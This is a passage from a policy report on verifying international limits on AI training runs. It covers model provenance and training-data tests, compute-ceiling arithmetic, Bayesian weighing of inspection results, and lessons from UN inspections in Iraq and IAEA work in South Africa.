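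Deliberate changes can also weaken the signal. In one test on small models, reducing the score to the level of an unrelated model lowered performance by about 1.5%, and keeping it reliably below that level lowered performance by 12%. Distillation avoids the test altogether. Student models scored about 0.002 because they start from fresh weights and copy only the teacher model's behaviour.

Other tests need only a model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending the same prompts to two models and checking whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. An inspector could use this test on a model available only through an online service. It doesn't show which model descends from the other either, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes.

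*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which a developer presents the training data. Models tend to remember text they saw later in training better, so what a descendant remembers should partly reflect the order used for the original model. An independently trained model's memory should be unrelated to that order. The tester can therefore calculate the exact probability of a false match, but needs the original developer's data order and either a great deal of output or the means to retrain several models.

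### Can tests identify the training data?

An inspector may also want to know whether a developer trained a model on particular data, for instance to check a declaration. Membership inference tests try to establish this from how well the model predicts a text, but a model can also predict a text well because the text is easy to predict.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 such tests on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. The researchers matched texts from the training data with similar texts from outside it, controlling for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. A program that had the texts but not the model did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

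The best tests ranked a text the model was trained on above one it was not trained on 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One of these tests, also among the simplest, compares the model's prediction error with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Results were better for curated maths problems than for other data. They improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion weights, but not between 13 billion and 32 billion.

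Inspectors could try to make up for this by testing thousands of texts, which would average out random errors but not errors caused by a poor choice of comparison texts. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups of texts, some tests' scores moved by up to 42 percentage points, more than twice the best tests' advantage over guessing. A state could always argue that the inspectors had chosen the wrong comparison texts.

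It can be unclear what counts as having been in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, and that a training text may be only a paraphrase of the one being tested. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that good average accuracy does not guarantee a correct result in an individual case. It proposes selecting a set of texts so that the expected share of false identifications is limited. Inspectors would want some such limit before making an accusation.

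The general mix of data may be easier to recover. *WARP* (2026) reports estimating the share of each type of text from the weights, with average errors of about 5 percentage points for the BERT model and 10 for GPT-2 Small. Both models are tiny by current standards. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) instead selects public texts that can train a model to similar performance. These substitutes may indicate what kind of data the developer used for fine-tuning, but they don't reveal the original texts or the amount of computation.

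### When only the effects are visible

A state might never give outsiders access to a forbidden model. If it used the model for cyber operations or weapons research, other states would see only the results, and they would see nothing if it kept the model unused. The first visible sign might come years after the training run.

Even an impressive result can have explanations other than a secret large training run. Human experts may have produced it, or the state may have run a public model with a lot of compute, stolen a foreign model or found a better algorithm. A secret run becomes a more convincing explanation when no known model can match the result at any reasonable cost.

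That evidence gets weaker as other developers catch up. In 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models on average. Models small enough to run on a consumer GPU caught up within a year. If a secret model is only slightly better than the public frontier, the state's results might look unusual for only a few months.

Observers could also look for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, benchmark scores usually revealed within two or three months that the rate of progress had doubled. But their method raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

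Faster progress would not necessarily mean larger training runs, either. On real data, the method found that progress became 1.95 times as fast starting in April 2024, and Ho and colleagues think reasoning models explain much of the rapid progress that followed. More importantly, the method relies on published scores, so it could detect a secret model only if that model helped its owner release better public models.

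Text that the secret model has written would be more useful. An observer can also apply the tests based on the order of training data to text alone, and with enough text might establish that the model descends from a particular known one. This would be good evidence that the state had taken and adapted somebody else's model, but would not show how much training the state had added.

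## What can a single inspection prove about the past?

Suppose inspectors are allowed into a data centre a few months after a suspected training run, but nobody installed monitoring equipment there before the run. They can count the chips, search the drives, read whatever records the operator still has and interview staff.

If the site is small or new, simple arithmetic may be enough to show that its chips could not have carried out a run above the treaty's limit. At a large site, inspectors might prove a violation by finding the right files, but finding nothing would not rule one out.

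Treaty proposals mostly don't address undeclared training runs that have already ended. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, distinguish checks that catch forbidden work while it is running from audits that catch false declarations about runs a state has admitted to. An undeclared past run can escape both. Wasil and colleagues list data centre inspections as a way to detect forbidden training, but they add that the chips would probably need activity logs.

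### What inspectors can establish

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrast AI with chemical weapons. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has probably found a violation. The same AI accelerators can train medical models or cyberweapons, so finding them shows what the site could do but little else.

| Question about the site | What one visit can do | Reason |
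|---|---|---|
| How many working accelerators does it have now? | Establish the answer | Inspectors can count them and test a sample |
| Could these chips have done a run above the limit? | Establish the answer, if the chips' history is known | Their number, speed and age set a maximum |
| Did the operator cooperate? | Establish the answer | Inspectors experience a refusal directly |
| Did somebody carry out a run above the limit? | Establish a yes, if the right files survive | Innocent sites almost never have such files |
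| Did the chips mostly train models? | Make an answer more likely | Energy records, hardware ageing and staff accounts each fit several histories |
| Has the owner swapped chips? | Make an answer more likely | Serial numbers may not match purchase records |
| Did a large site stay within the limit? | Cannot reach a yes | The chips could have done far more than the limit, and nobody reliably recorded what they did |
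| Did the site do part of a run shared with other sites? | Usually cannot reach an answer | Much of the evidence is elsewhere |
| Where are the copies of the weights? | Cannot reach a complete answer | Copying a file doesn't change the original |

The table includes cooperation because a refusal can also be evidence. Baker and colleagues note that a state in violation might refuse to cooperate with verification. Other states could then presume it has something to hide, and a treaty could make the refusal itself a breach.

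### The compute ceiling

A compute ceiling is the most FLOP that a known set of chips could have performed in a known time:

ceiling = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time since installation.

If the ceiling is below the treaty's limit, those chips cannot have carried out a forbidden run on their own, whatever software the owner used. The same formula gives the least time that a run needs. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP and 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, it is

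10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15) = 10^8 seconds, or about 1,157 days.

| Accelerators | Least time for 10^26 FLOP | Least time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,157 days | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | Under 3 hours |

An inspector who finds 1,000 chips installed two years ago can clear them under the higher limit, because they cannot have done more than 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector can also clear 10,000 chips installed 90 days ago, but not 10,000 chips installed a year ago. A site with 100,000 chips cannot be cleared after its twelfth day. If only part of a site's history is in doubt, such as a gap between observations, the inspector can use the length of that period instead of the chips' full age. For a six-month gap, the inspector can clear any site with fewer than about 6,300 chips.

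The largest sites are far too fast for this method. Epoch AI's current entry for Colossus 2, in Memphis, lists computing power equal to almost 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists less electrical power for the site, so the number may be closer to a million. Even a million would need only 28 hours to reach the treaty's limit. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the limit stays the same, the minimum time needed to reach it at the record-holding site halves every seven months.

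Developers already use this kind of calculation to show that they are below a legal threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, puts the training compute of the larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The same chips could have performed 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP in the same time at full speed. Both figures are far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the conclusion does not depend on the estimate of how efficiently the chips worked.

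An inspector should also assume full speed. *Thomson* reports an efficiency of 85% in one stage of training and an average of 35% in another. Assuming a typical 40% would make the least times in the table two and a half times as long and clear many more sites, but it could clear a site that had done twice as much as the inspector thought possible.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* exempts clusters from monitoring if they have no more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It calculates that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where training is banned outright. At full speed they would reach 10^24 FLOP in one year, so an inspector who wanted certainty could rule out a banned run only if the cluster had been operating for less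 than a year.

### What can make the ceiling wrong

The ceiling covers only the chips the inspector sees, which may not be the ones used for the training. An owner could have moved 9,000 chips out a month before the visit and left 1,000 behind. The chips left behind might also have been used elsewhere before they arrived.

Ordinary repairs replace too few chips to explain a large change in a site's stock. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. If inspectors find that 3,000 of the 10,000 are new, they should ask what happened to the old ones.

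Inspectors need earlier records to check a site's chips. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they know which chips should be there. The US agency that enforces export controls has records of shipments, but these show the total sent over time, not what a site holds today. *An International Agreement* would have states register their chip clusters, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. States would also keep counting broken chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction.

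Serial numbers can also mislead. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers, which stood in for machines that were already gone during an inspection. Inspectors who count fake chips will overestimate what the site could have done, so they won't wrongly clear it, but the real chips may be working at a site they don't know about. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs, and suggest cryptographically verifying the identity of a sample of switched-on chips.

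A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses 2 × 10^15 for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. At that speed, 10,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations in 58 days instead of 116. *An International Agreement* counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an inspector applying it would have to use the faster speed. Newer chips are also faster, and 10,000 of NVIDIA's B200s would need 51 days at the 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second that *Thomson* gives.

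Splitting a run across sites causes a more serious problem. Suppose an inspector visits a site with 5,000 chips installed 200 days ago. Those chips can have performed at most 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the limit of 10^26, but twenty such sites together could have performed 1.7 × 10^27, or 17 times the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar example, in which a state uses 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each instead of one with 100,000. The report argues that a state determined to break the agreement could easily afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. A 30% slowdown would raise the minimum time for 10^26 FLOP on those 100,000 chips from 12 days to 15.

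Inspectors can deal with this by adding up the ceilings of all the sites that could have worked together, but they then need a complete list of those sites and who used each one. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. An inspector investigating a developer would have to include the chips it rents.

### How much work a large site would have to account for

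To clear a large site, inspectors would have to subtract the work they know was permitted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how an operator could keep a register of what its chips did, let others verify the entries, and then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the same method and adds that the recorded total has to match the data centre's full capacity, including idle time.

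Such a register must be nearly complete to rule out a hidden training run. In one year, 100,000 chips could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would use only about 3% of that. The operator would therefore have to account for 97% of the site's capacity, or 99.7% if the site had a million chips.

The operator of an unmonitored site probably wouldn't have records this complete, and inspectors would have little reason to trust them if it did. MIRI says that logging and verifying what chips do can provide strong evidence that nobody used them for illegal training. But this has to be set up before the run. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would require major investment in developing and installing the means of verification.

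### Why a checkpoint proves more than a clean site

The most incriminating thing an inspector could find is probably a checkpoint. Finished weights reveal the size of the model but not how long it trained. A checkpoint saved for restarting a run usually also contains the running statistics and the number of training steps so far. Suppose it records 1.25 million steps, and the settings stored with it give 16 million tokens per step. The model has then trained on 20 trillion tokens. If it uses a trillion weights on each token, the usual rule of thumb gives

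6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is above a limit of 10^26.

The state might say that a foreign agency planted the files, much as Iran suggested sabotage to explain uranium particles. If two successive checkpoints and the data used between them survive, inspectors could repeat that stretch of training and see whether the first checkpoint leads to the second. Faking the pair would have required at least that much training. The files might still have come from another building, but the run would be a violation anywhere in the state's territory.

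An inspection that finds nothing proves much less than one that finds evidence of a violation, because a guilty owner may have deleted the files or kept them elsewhere. The strength of a negative result depends on how likely the inspection was to find evidence if there had been a violation.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, can quantify this. The figures below are illustrative because there have been no inspections under such a treaty. They assume treaty violations at 100 of 1,000 sites, so each site has a 10% chance of being in violation before the visit. Inspectors wrongly raise an alarm at 2% of the compliant sites. The columns compare a visit that detects 80% of violations with one that detects 5%.

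| | Visit detects 80% | Visit detects 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty sites that look clean | 20 | 95 |
| Innocent sites that look clean | 882 | 882 |
| Chance of guilt after a clean result | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Guilty sites that raise an alarm | 80 | 5 |
| Innocent sites that raise an alarm | 18 | 18 |
| Chance of guilt after an alarm | 82% | 22% |

A clean result from the better visit lowers suspicion from 10% to about 2%, while one from the worse visit barely changes it. Nuclear inspectors aim for a higher detection rate than either visit achieves. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives their target as detecting about 90% of significant diversions of material. In this example, a clean result from a visit that good would lower suspicion to 1.1%.

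The figure in the last row is only 22% because it covers all alarms, and many would come from something ambiguous, such as a missing log. A checkpoint from a run above the limit is much stronger evidence because an innocent site would hardly ever have one. If inspectors wrongly reported such a checkpoint at only one innocent site in 10,000, a report would mean a 98% chance of guilt. But the visit would still miss 95% of violations, so finding nothing would provide almost no reassurance.

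Governments would have to decide how much suspicion they could tolerate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

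### Why more visits may not help

If one inspection detects only 5% of violations, whether more inspections would help depends on why the first one missed the other 95%.

Suppose the evidence is on the site's drives, but inspectors can examine only one drive in twenty per visit. If each visit covers different drives, twenty visits will cover them all. Now suppose instead that in 95% of violations the owner has removed everything the inspectors know how to recognise. In those cases, later teams will find the same empty drives as the first. After ten clean visits, the chance of guilt would still be about 9.7%, the same as after the first.

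Even ten clean inspections would lower the suspicion only to about 7.5% if each had an independent 5% chance of detecting a violation and false alarms were also independent. A single clean inspection with an 80% chance of detection would lower it much further.

Repeated checks work much better during a run, because the chips keep producing new evidence. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter detected most disguised runs over a full day, even when the disguise hid most five-minute periods. After the run ends, later visits can examine only what the first one could have, and probably less.

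Inspectors would gain more from a different kind of evidence than from searching the same drives again. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where, according to Avellar and Grunewald, its reliance on routine facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. More visits to the same facilities would not have revealed places inspectors had no reason to visit. The agency later began to use a broader range of information about each state.

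### Could the fear of a mistake deter cheating?

Cheaters make mistakes when they hide evidence. An engineer might keep a copy of a log, or a backup system might save a checkpoint that nobody remembers to delete. A government that can't be sure it could remove all the evidence might decide not to risk a forbidden run.

A large run gives an operator who wants to hide it many chances to make mistakes. The operator needs checkpoints, and the cluster that Lablup studied saved hundreds of them. Someone would have to track down every copy, and might leave new evidence while doing so.

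A simple model shows how much deterrence this could provide. If a government weighs only expected gains and losses, and keeps the gains even if others catch it, it will hold back when

chance of getting caught × loss if caught > gain from the run.

With a 5% chance of getting caught, the loss would have to be more than 20 times the gain to deter the government, but with an 80% chance it would only have to be more than 1.25 times. Deterrence depends on the chance the government believes it faces, which may be higher than the true one. If it believes the chance is 20%, a loss of more than five times the gain will deter it.

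But the government knows much more than the inspectors about what evidence might remain. It knows which chips it used and where it stored the files, and its own experts can search the site before the inspectors arrive. It can't check people's memories in the same way. In the earlier example, where 20 people each have a 1% chance of reporting a run, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. Adding an independent 5% chance of detection from an inspection raises the total only to 22%, so most of the deterrence would come from the witnesses. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

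There is little direct evidence about deterrence, since no state has yet had to decide whether to violate such a treaty. In the Super Micro case, an alleged scheme came to light even though the participants had prepared for inspections. But that scheme involved smuggling physical goods, and the accused were private individuals whom American prosecutors could charge, so the case is weak evidence about whether a government could hide a computation in its own data centre.

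Avellar and Grunewald argue that checks can be useful even if cheaters can evade them, because evasion takes money and effort, and it takes more of both when inspectors use several checks together. This is plausible for a small company that resells chips, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a model may be willing to spend much more.

The nuclear record isn't very encouraging either. Iran's secret centrifuge tests and Syria's reactor both came after the IAEA had started using environmental sampling. Both governments went ahead even though they faced a far greater risk of exposure than a developer who deletes a checkpoint. Other governments may have dropped similar plans because they feared discovery, but a programme that never started would be very hard to find in the record.

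## How have inspectors reconstructed past work when physical traces were missing?

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to work out whether Iraq had made biological weapons in buildings it had already scrubbed. Around the same time, the IAEA had to judge whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it had enriched since the 1970s, partly in a plant workers had since dismantled. Both teams relied mainly on purchase records, operating logs and conversations with the people involved. In Iraq, inspectors took four years to get a confession and never produced a full account. In South Africa, they reached their first conclusions within a year, largely because the government opened its files.

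### Iraq's missing growth medium

In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its biological weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the declaration. Iraq said it had none. In August it admitted to a small military research programme at one site, and it kept to that account for almost four years.

Before the inspectors arrived, Iraq had cleaned every production site, removed documents, rearranged equipment and prepared cover stories, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), a review by the body that replaced UNSCOM. Iraq presented its main weapons factory, Al Hakam, as a plant for making animal feed. Inspectors took samples there in September 1991, and the laboratory found no biological agents. On later visits they noticed bunkers and air defences that made little sense for an animal feed plant. But they also expected a factory handling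 dangerous bacteria to have the safety features that were standard in their own countries, and Al Hakam lacked them.

UNSCOM's breakthrough came in late 1994, when it discovered that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories and factories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospital tests and that somebody had ordered too much by mistake.

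UNSCOM's April 1995 report (United Nations, 1995) explains why Iraq's claim that the growth medium was for hospitals was implausible. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the shipment would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. Hospitals normally buy medium in packs of up to a kilogram because it spoils quickly once opened, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It also lacked the types that hospitals use most, though it was suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

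Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. They could then estimate how much Iraq had to explain:

unexplained medium = imports − remaining stock − plausible civilian use.

Even if hospitals had used 200 kg of this shipment every year from 1988 to 1994, they would have used only 1.4 tonnes. That leaves 15.6 tonnes (39 − 22 − 1.4).

Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of growth medium to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed it along with the paperwork. By this account, Iraq had sent medium only to regions that later had riots, and it never tried to resupply the hospitals, although it had tonnes left. Iraq produced delivery documents and then admitted that it had "recreated" them. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a former inspector's account, gives slightly larger figures, 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing, because it covers all imports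 before 1991.

### What made Iraq admit it

The missing medium showed that Iraq was hiding something, but not that it had made weapons. The case was stronger because Iraq had also bought a dryer that could produce particles small enough to spread a biological agent efficiently, and a potential supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent anthrax strains. UNSCOM also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996) recounts that in February 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusion that Al Hakam was a weapons factory.

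On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, though it denied putting them into weapons. General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, did not leave the country until 7 August, so his defection cannot explain this first admission. UNMOVIC credits pressure from inspectors who had learned about the growth medium. Accounting for the medium had made Iraq's earlier story very hard to defend. Iraq also had a reason to change its story, because it wanted economic sanctions lifted. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), it had said in May that it would address the biological question if the prospects for lifting them looked good.

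After Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq admitted on 17 August that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and blamed him for hiding this. Three days later, an Iraqi minister directed the inspectors to a farm, where they found more than half a million pages of documents in a locked chicken house. Most concerned the nuclear programme. The biological ones were only a fraction of what the work must have generated, but they showed that Iraq had edited the research papers it gave inspectors in 1991.

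Sampling helped little until inspectors knew where to look. They later found traces of anthrax on the remains of missile warheads, in places that contradicted Iraq's account of how it had destroyed them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reports that UNSCOM also found anthrax in two fermenters and a mobile tank at a vaccine plant. The clean-up had therefore left some traces, but the negative samples from 1991 had supported Iraq's cover story.

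The Al Dawrah vaccine plant resembles an AI data centre that mostly does permitted work. A foreign company had built it to make vaccine for farm animals, but Iraq used its existing fermenters to make about 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin between November 1990 and mid-January 1991. Inspectors visited several times from September 1991, saw that the equipment could make weapons, and judged the plant legitimate because nobody had altered its design. They found no evidence of the weapons work until Iraq declared it in 1995. UNMOVIC concluded that such a conversion is hard to detect when it is brief and needs only minor adjustments.

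### Why nobody could establish how much Iraq had made

After 1995, Iraq declared that it had produced about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax, but it handed over production records for only one year. UNSCOM therefore had to estimate output from the size of the fermenters, the available growth medium, and the time and staff that Iraq could have used.

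UNSCOM's assessment of January 1999, which Türk and van Walsum (1999) circulated in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*, calculates how much Al Hakam could have produced. Its main fermenters held 14,060 litres and could finish a batch every five days. UNSCOM estimated their capacity at about 820,000 litres a year, or 82,000 litres after concentration. Iraq declared that Al Hakam produced 14,425 litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin in 1990, less than a fifth of the concentrated figure.

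Like a compute ceiling, this could show that Iraq was able to make far more than it declared, but not whether it had done so. The growth medium could have provided a tighter limit, but UNSCOM found that its import figures didn't match Iraq's and that there were no records of use. It also suspected that Iraq had adjusted its declared production to fit the amount of medium inspectors knew was missing. A former worker later told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kg of medium Iraq had reported as lost had been used to make undeclared anthrax.

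Iraq made the problem worse by secretly destroying weapons and documents in 1991. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* records that in July 1998 a group of international experts concluded they could not verify Iraq's biological declaration as a whole. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpile of biological weapons. Missing quantities had been good evidence of past production but poor evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says that it is often impossible for a country to prove a negative.

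### South Africa's old logbooks

South Africa agreed to inspections in September 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the country's declaration of nuclear material and facilities was complete. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) describes this work, which ran from December 1991 to August 1992.

The most difficult site was a pilot enrichment plant that had produced highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989. Workers had already removed the equipment for the most highly enriched stages. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. When the inspectors said these were not enough, it added accounting records, import data, its own estimates of yearly losses, and figures for electricity use since 1980. Inspection agreements required states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

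Enrichment doesn't destroy uranium-235, so inspectors can check a plant's accounts with a material balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the leftovers + losses.

When the IAEA did this for the pilot plant, the two sides did not match. The agency said this was because managers had carefully measured the valuable enriched product but had no formal system for checking measurements of the leftovers, which were worth little. If a plant has 300 tonnes of leftovers, an error of just 0.01 percentage points in their measured share of uranium-235 amounts to 30 kg. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

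The inspectors therefore tested the declared production in other ways. A plant that had secretly made much more enriched uranium would probably have used more electricity or run for longer. The inspectors compared electricity use with records of when equipment was working, what went into the plant and what came out. They also made random checks of the data and studied periods of unusual production in detail. The records agreed with each other and with the declared output over the plant's 15-year life.

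The team also analysed uranium samples to see whether the plant had used imported low-enriched uranium as its starting material, which would have let it produce highly enriched uranium faster. The team found no sign of this. South Africa let the inspectors go everywhere they asked, including a military range in the Kalahari, although it withheld some shipping papers to protect its suppliers. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

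Six months later, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) puts the number at seven, while *South Africa* (2023), an archive entry about the inspections, puts it at six. According to the archive entry, South Africa said it had already destroyed the weapons' components, drawings and software. The IAEA brought in weapons experts and widened its investigation.

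The uranium accounts could still be correct after the announcement, because a material balance counts a kilogram of uranium the same way whether or not it has been inside a bomb. But the IAEA had spent nine months working with a cooperative government and unusually good records, and its report contained nothing about the weapons. UNMOVIC notes that inspectors eventually accepted South Africa's declarations. They never fully removed the measurement uncertainty in the old accounts, but they could accept it because the other evidence was consistent and the government kept answering their questions.

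### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no system for verifying compliance, and the last major attempt to create one failed in 2001. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* explains why governments are reluctant to admit inspectors. Weapons work can look like legitimate research, a laboratory can clean up quickly, and a visit might reveal commercial or defence secrets.

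When the United States rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001, it argued that the inspections would do little to catch cheats and would put secrets at risk. These technical and political objections reinforced each other, since governments are less willing to reveal secrets to inspectors who may learn very little.

Dual use and easy cleaning are at most part of the explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors to ordinary chemical plants, many of which also handle dual-use materials. UNSCOM monitored 79 biological sites in Iraq, including breweries and vaccine plants, and The Trench reports that no evidence has emerged of banned biological work during the monitoring from 1995 to 1998. But Iraq accepted this monitoring under sanctions after losing a war. Governments negotiating voluntarily could refuse, and a history of secrecy and distrust gave them reasons to.

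The convention instead asks members to submit annual reports, which nobody inspects. In 2025, 113 states submitted reports, and 74 restricted access to theirs. AI treaties could face similar resistance, because training also uses ordinary equipment, leaves files that are easy to delete, and involves valuable secrets.

### Why computing time leaves no shortfall

UNSCOM could use growth medium as evidence because bacteria consume it. If Iraq had used a tonne to grow anthrax, it could not have shown inspectors that tonne later. A training run does not use up accelerators, so a state that imported 10,000 chips can still show inspectors all 10,000 afterwards.

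A training run uses chip-hours, but the hours when a chip sits idle are lost too, so no unused hours remain for an inspector to count. Unless somebody metered the work at the time, an inspector can calculate how many chip-hours a site had, but not how many went into training.

| Input | What happens when someone uses it | How much permitted work could explain | What a shortfall would show |
|---|---|---|---|
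| Growth medium in Iraq | Bacteria consume it | About 1.4 of 39 tonnes | Somebody used, hid or discarded the rest |
| Accelerators | They remain, slightly worn | All of them | Somebody moved, sold or destroyed chips |
| Chip-hours | They pass, as they would anyway | All of them at a busy site | Nothing, because unused hours cannot be counted |
| Electricity | It turns into heat | All of it at a busy site | Some work or waste that the operator has not explained |

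A material balance can still help inspectors find missing chips, but it must be very accurate. A 1% error in Epoch AI's count of the world's frontier AI chips would be about 200,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in six days at full speed. The IAEA faced a similar problem with South Africa's depleted uranium, where a small percentage error could hide a dangerous quantity.

Electricity is the closest AI equivalent to growth medium, since a site consumes it and another organisation often measures how much. But the argument in Iraq worked because hospitals needed so little medium, whereas serving millions of users could plausibly account for all the electricity a data centre uses.

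The comparison is more useful for a site with few users. Suppose a data centre used 216 million kilowatt-hours, as in the earlier example, and its customers' invoices account for between 60 and 120 million, depending on how efficiently it served them. That leaves at least 96 million kilowatt-hours unaccounted for, more than nine times what a run at the EU's threshold would need. If the invoices instead account for between 110 and 220 million, the remainder could be anything from zero to 106 million, and the inspector cannot tell whether there was a run.

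The operator of the site with few users could say that it had used the electricity for internal research or scientific simulations. Inspectors could then test that claim as UNSCOM tested the hospital story, by asking who ordered the work, who did it and where the results are.

### What AI inspectors could still copy

Iraq could invent deliveries to hospitals, but it couldn't control what its suppliers remembered or what the manufacturer had guaranteed. UNMOVIC (2005) found that more than 200 foreign suppliers had provided important technology, equipment and materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. AI inspectors could similarly check an operator's account against outside records, but this would work much less well in a state that makes its own chips, generates its own power and trains models only for itself.

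People were useful in Iraq mainly because inspectors could question them about specific facts. Officials had rehearsed their answers before the first inspection, but their accounts kept changing, and UNSCOM could compare each version with purchases and equipment. Iraq is also a good reason not to count on someone reporting a secret training run just because many people worked on it. UNSCOM knew of some 400 people who had contributed to the biological programme. By the earlier formula, if each had even a 1% chance of reporting it, at least one report was 98% likely. Yet Iraq maintained its false account for four years, and UNMOVIC attributes the first admission to procurement information.

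South Africa's records were convincing because different people had made them over many years, often for ordinary management or financial purposes. One log would have been easy to forge, but the forger would also have had to alter the electricity records, equipment records and product accounts to match. Inspectors could similarly check a data centre's scheduling log against its power use, storage growth, repairs and customer invoices. Agreement among these records is much weaker evidence if the operator produced them all after learning that inspectors were coming.

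Inspectors also need to avoid UNSCOM's mistake of expecting a secret programme to follow good practice. They might dismiss a group of older chips with slow connections because no leading company would train a model that way, but a government might accept the inefficiency to avoid detection.

A state that trained a forbidden model and later deleted it would be in much the same position as Iraq after it secretly destroyed its weapons. But Iraq could show inspectors warhead fragments and the places where it said it had destroyed the weapons, whereas a state that had deleted its model's weights would have only an empty drive to show.

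## Can data centres be made to keep a lasting record of what they computed?

A data centre could keep a record of its training runs that inspectors could check years later, but only if somebody set up the recording before the runs began. The main proposals work in a similar way. While the chips compute, a device takes a short fingerprint of the work and stores it where the owner can't alter it. The owner keeps the much larger files that explain the fingerprint. Inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random and ask for the matching files. Engineers have built parts of these systems, but nobody has yet shown that a complete system works on a large cluster.

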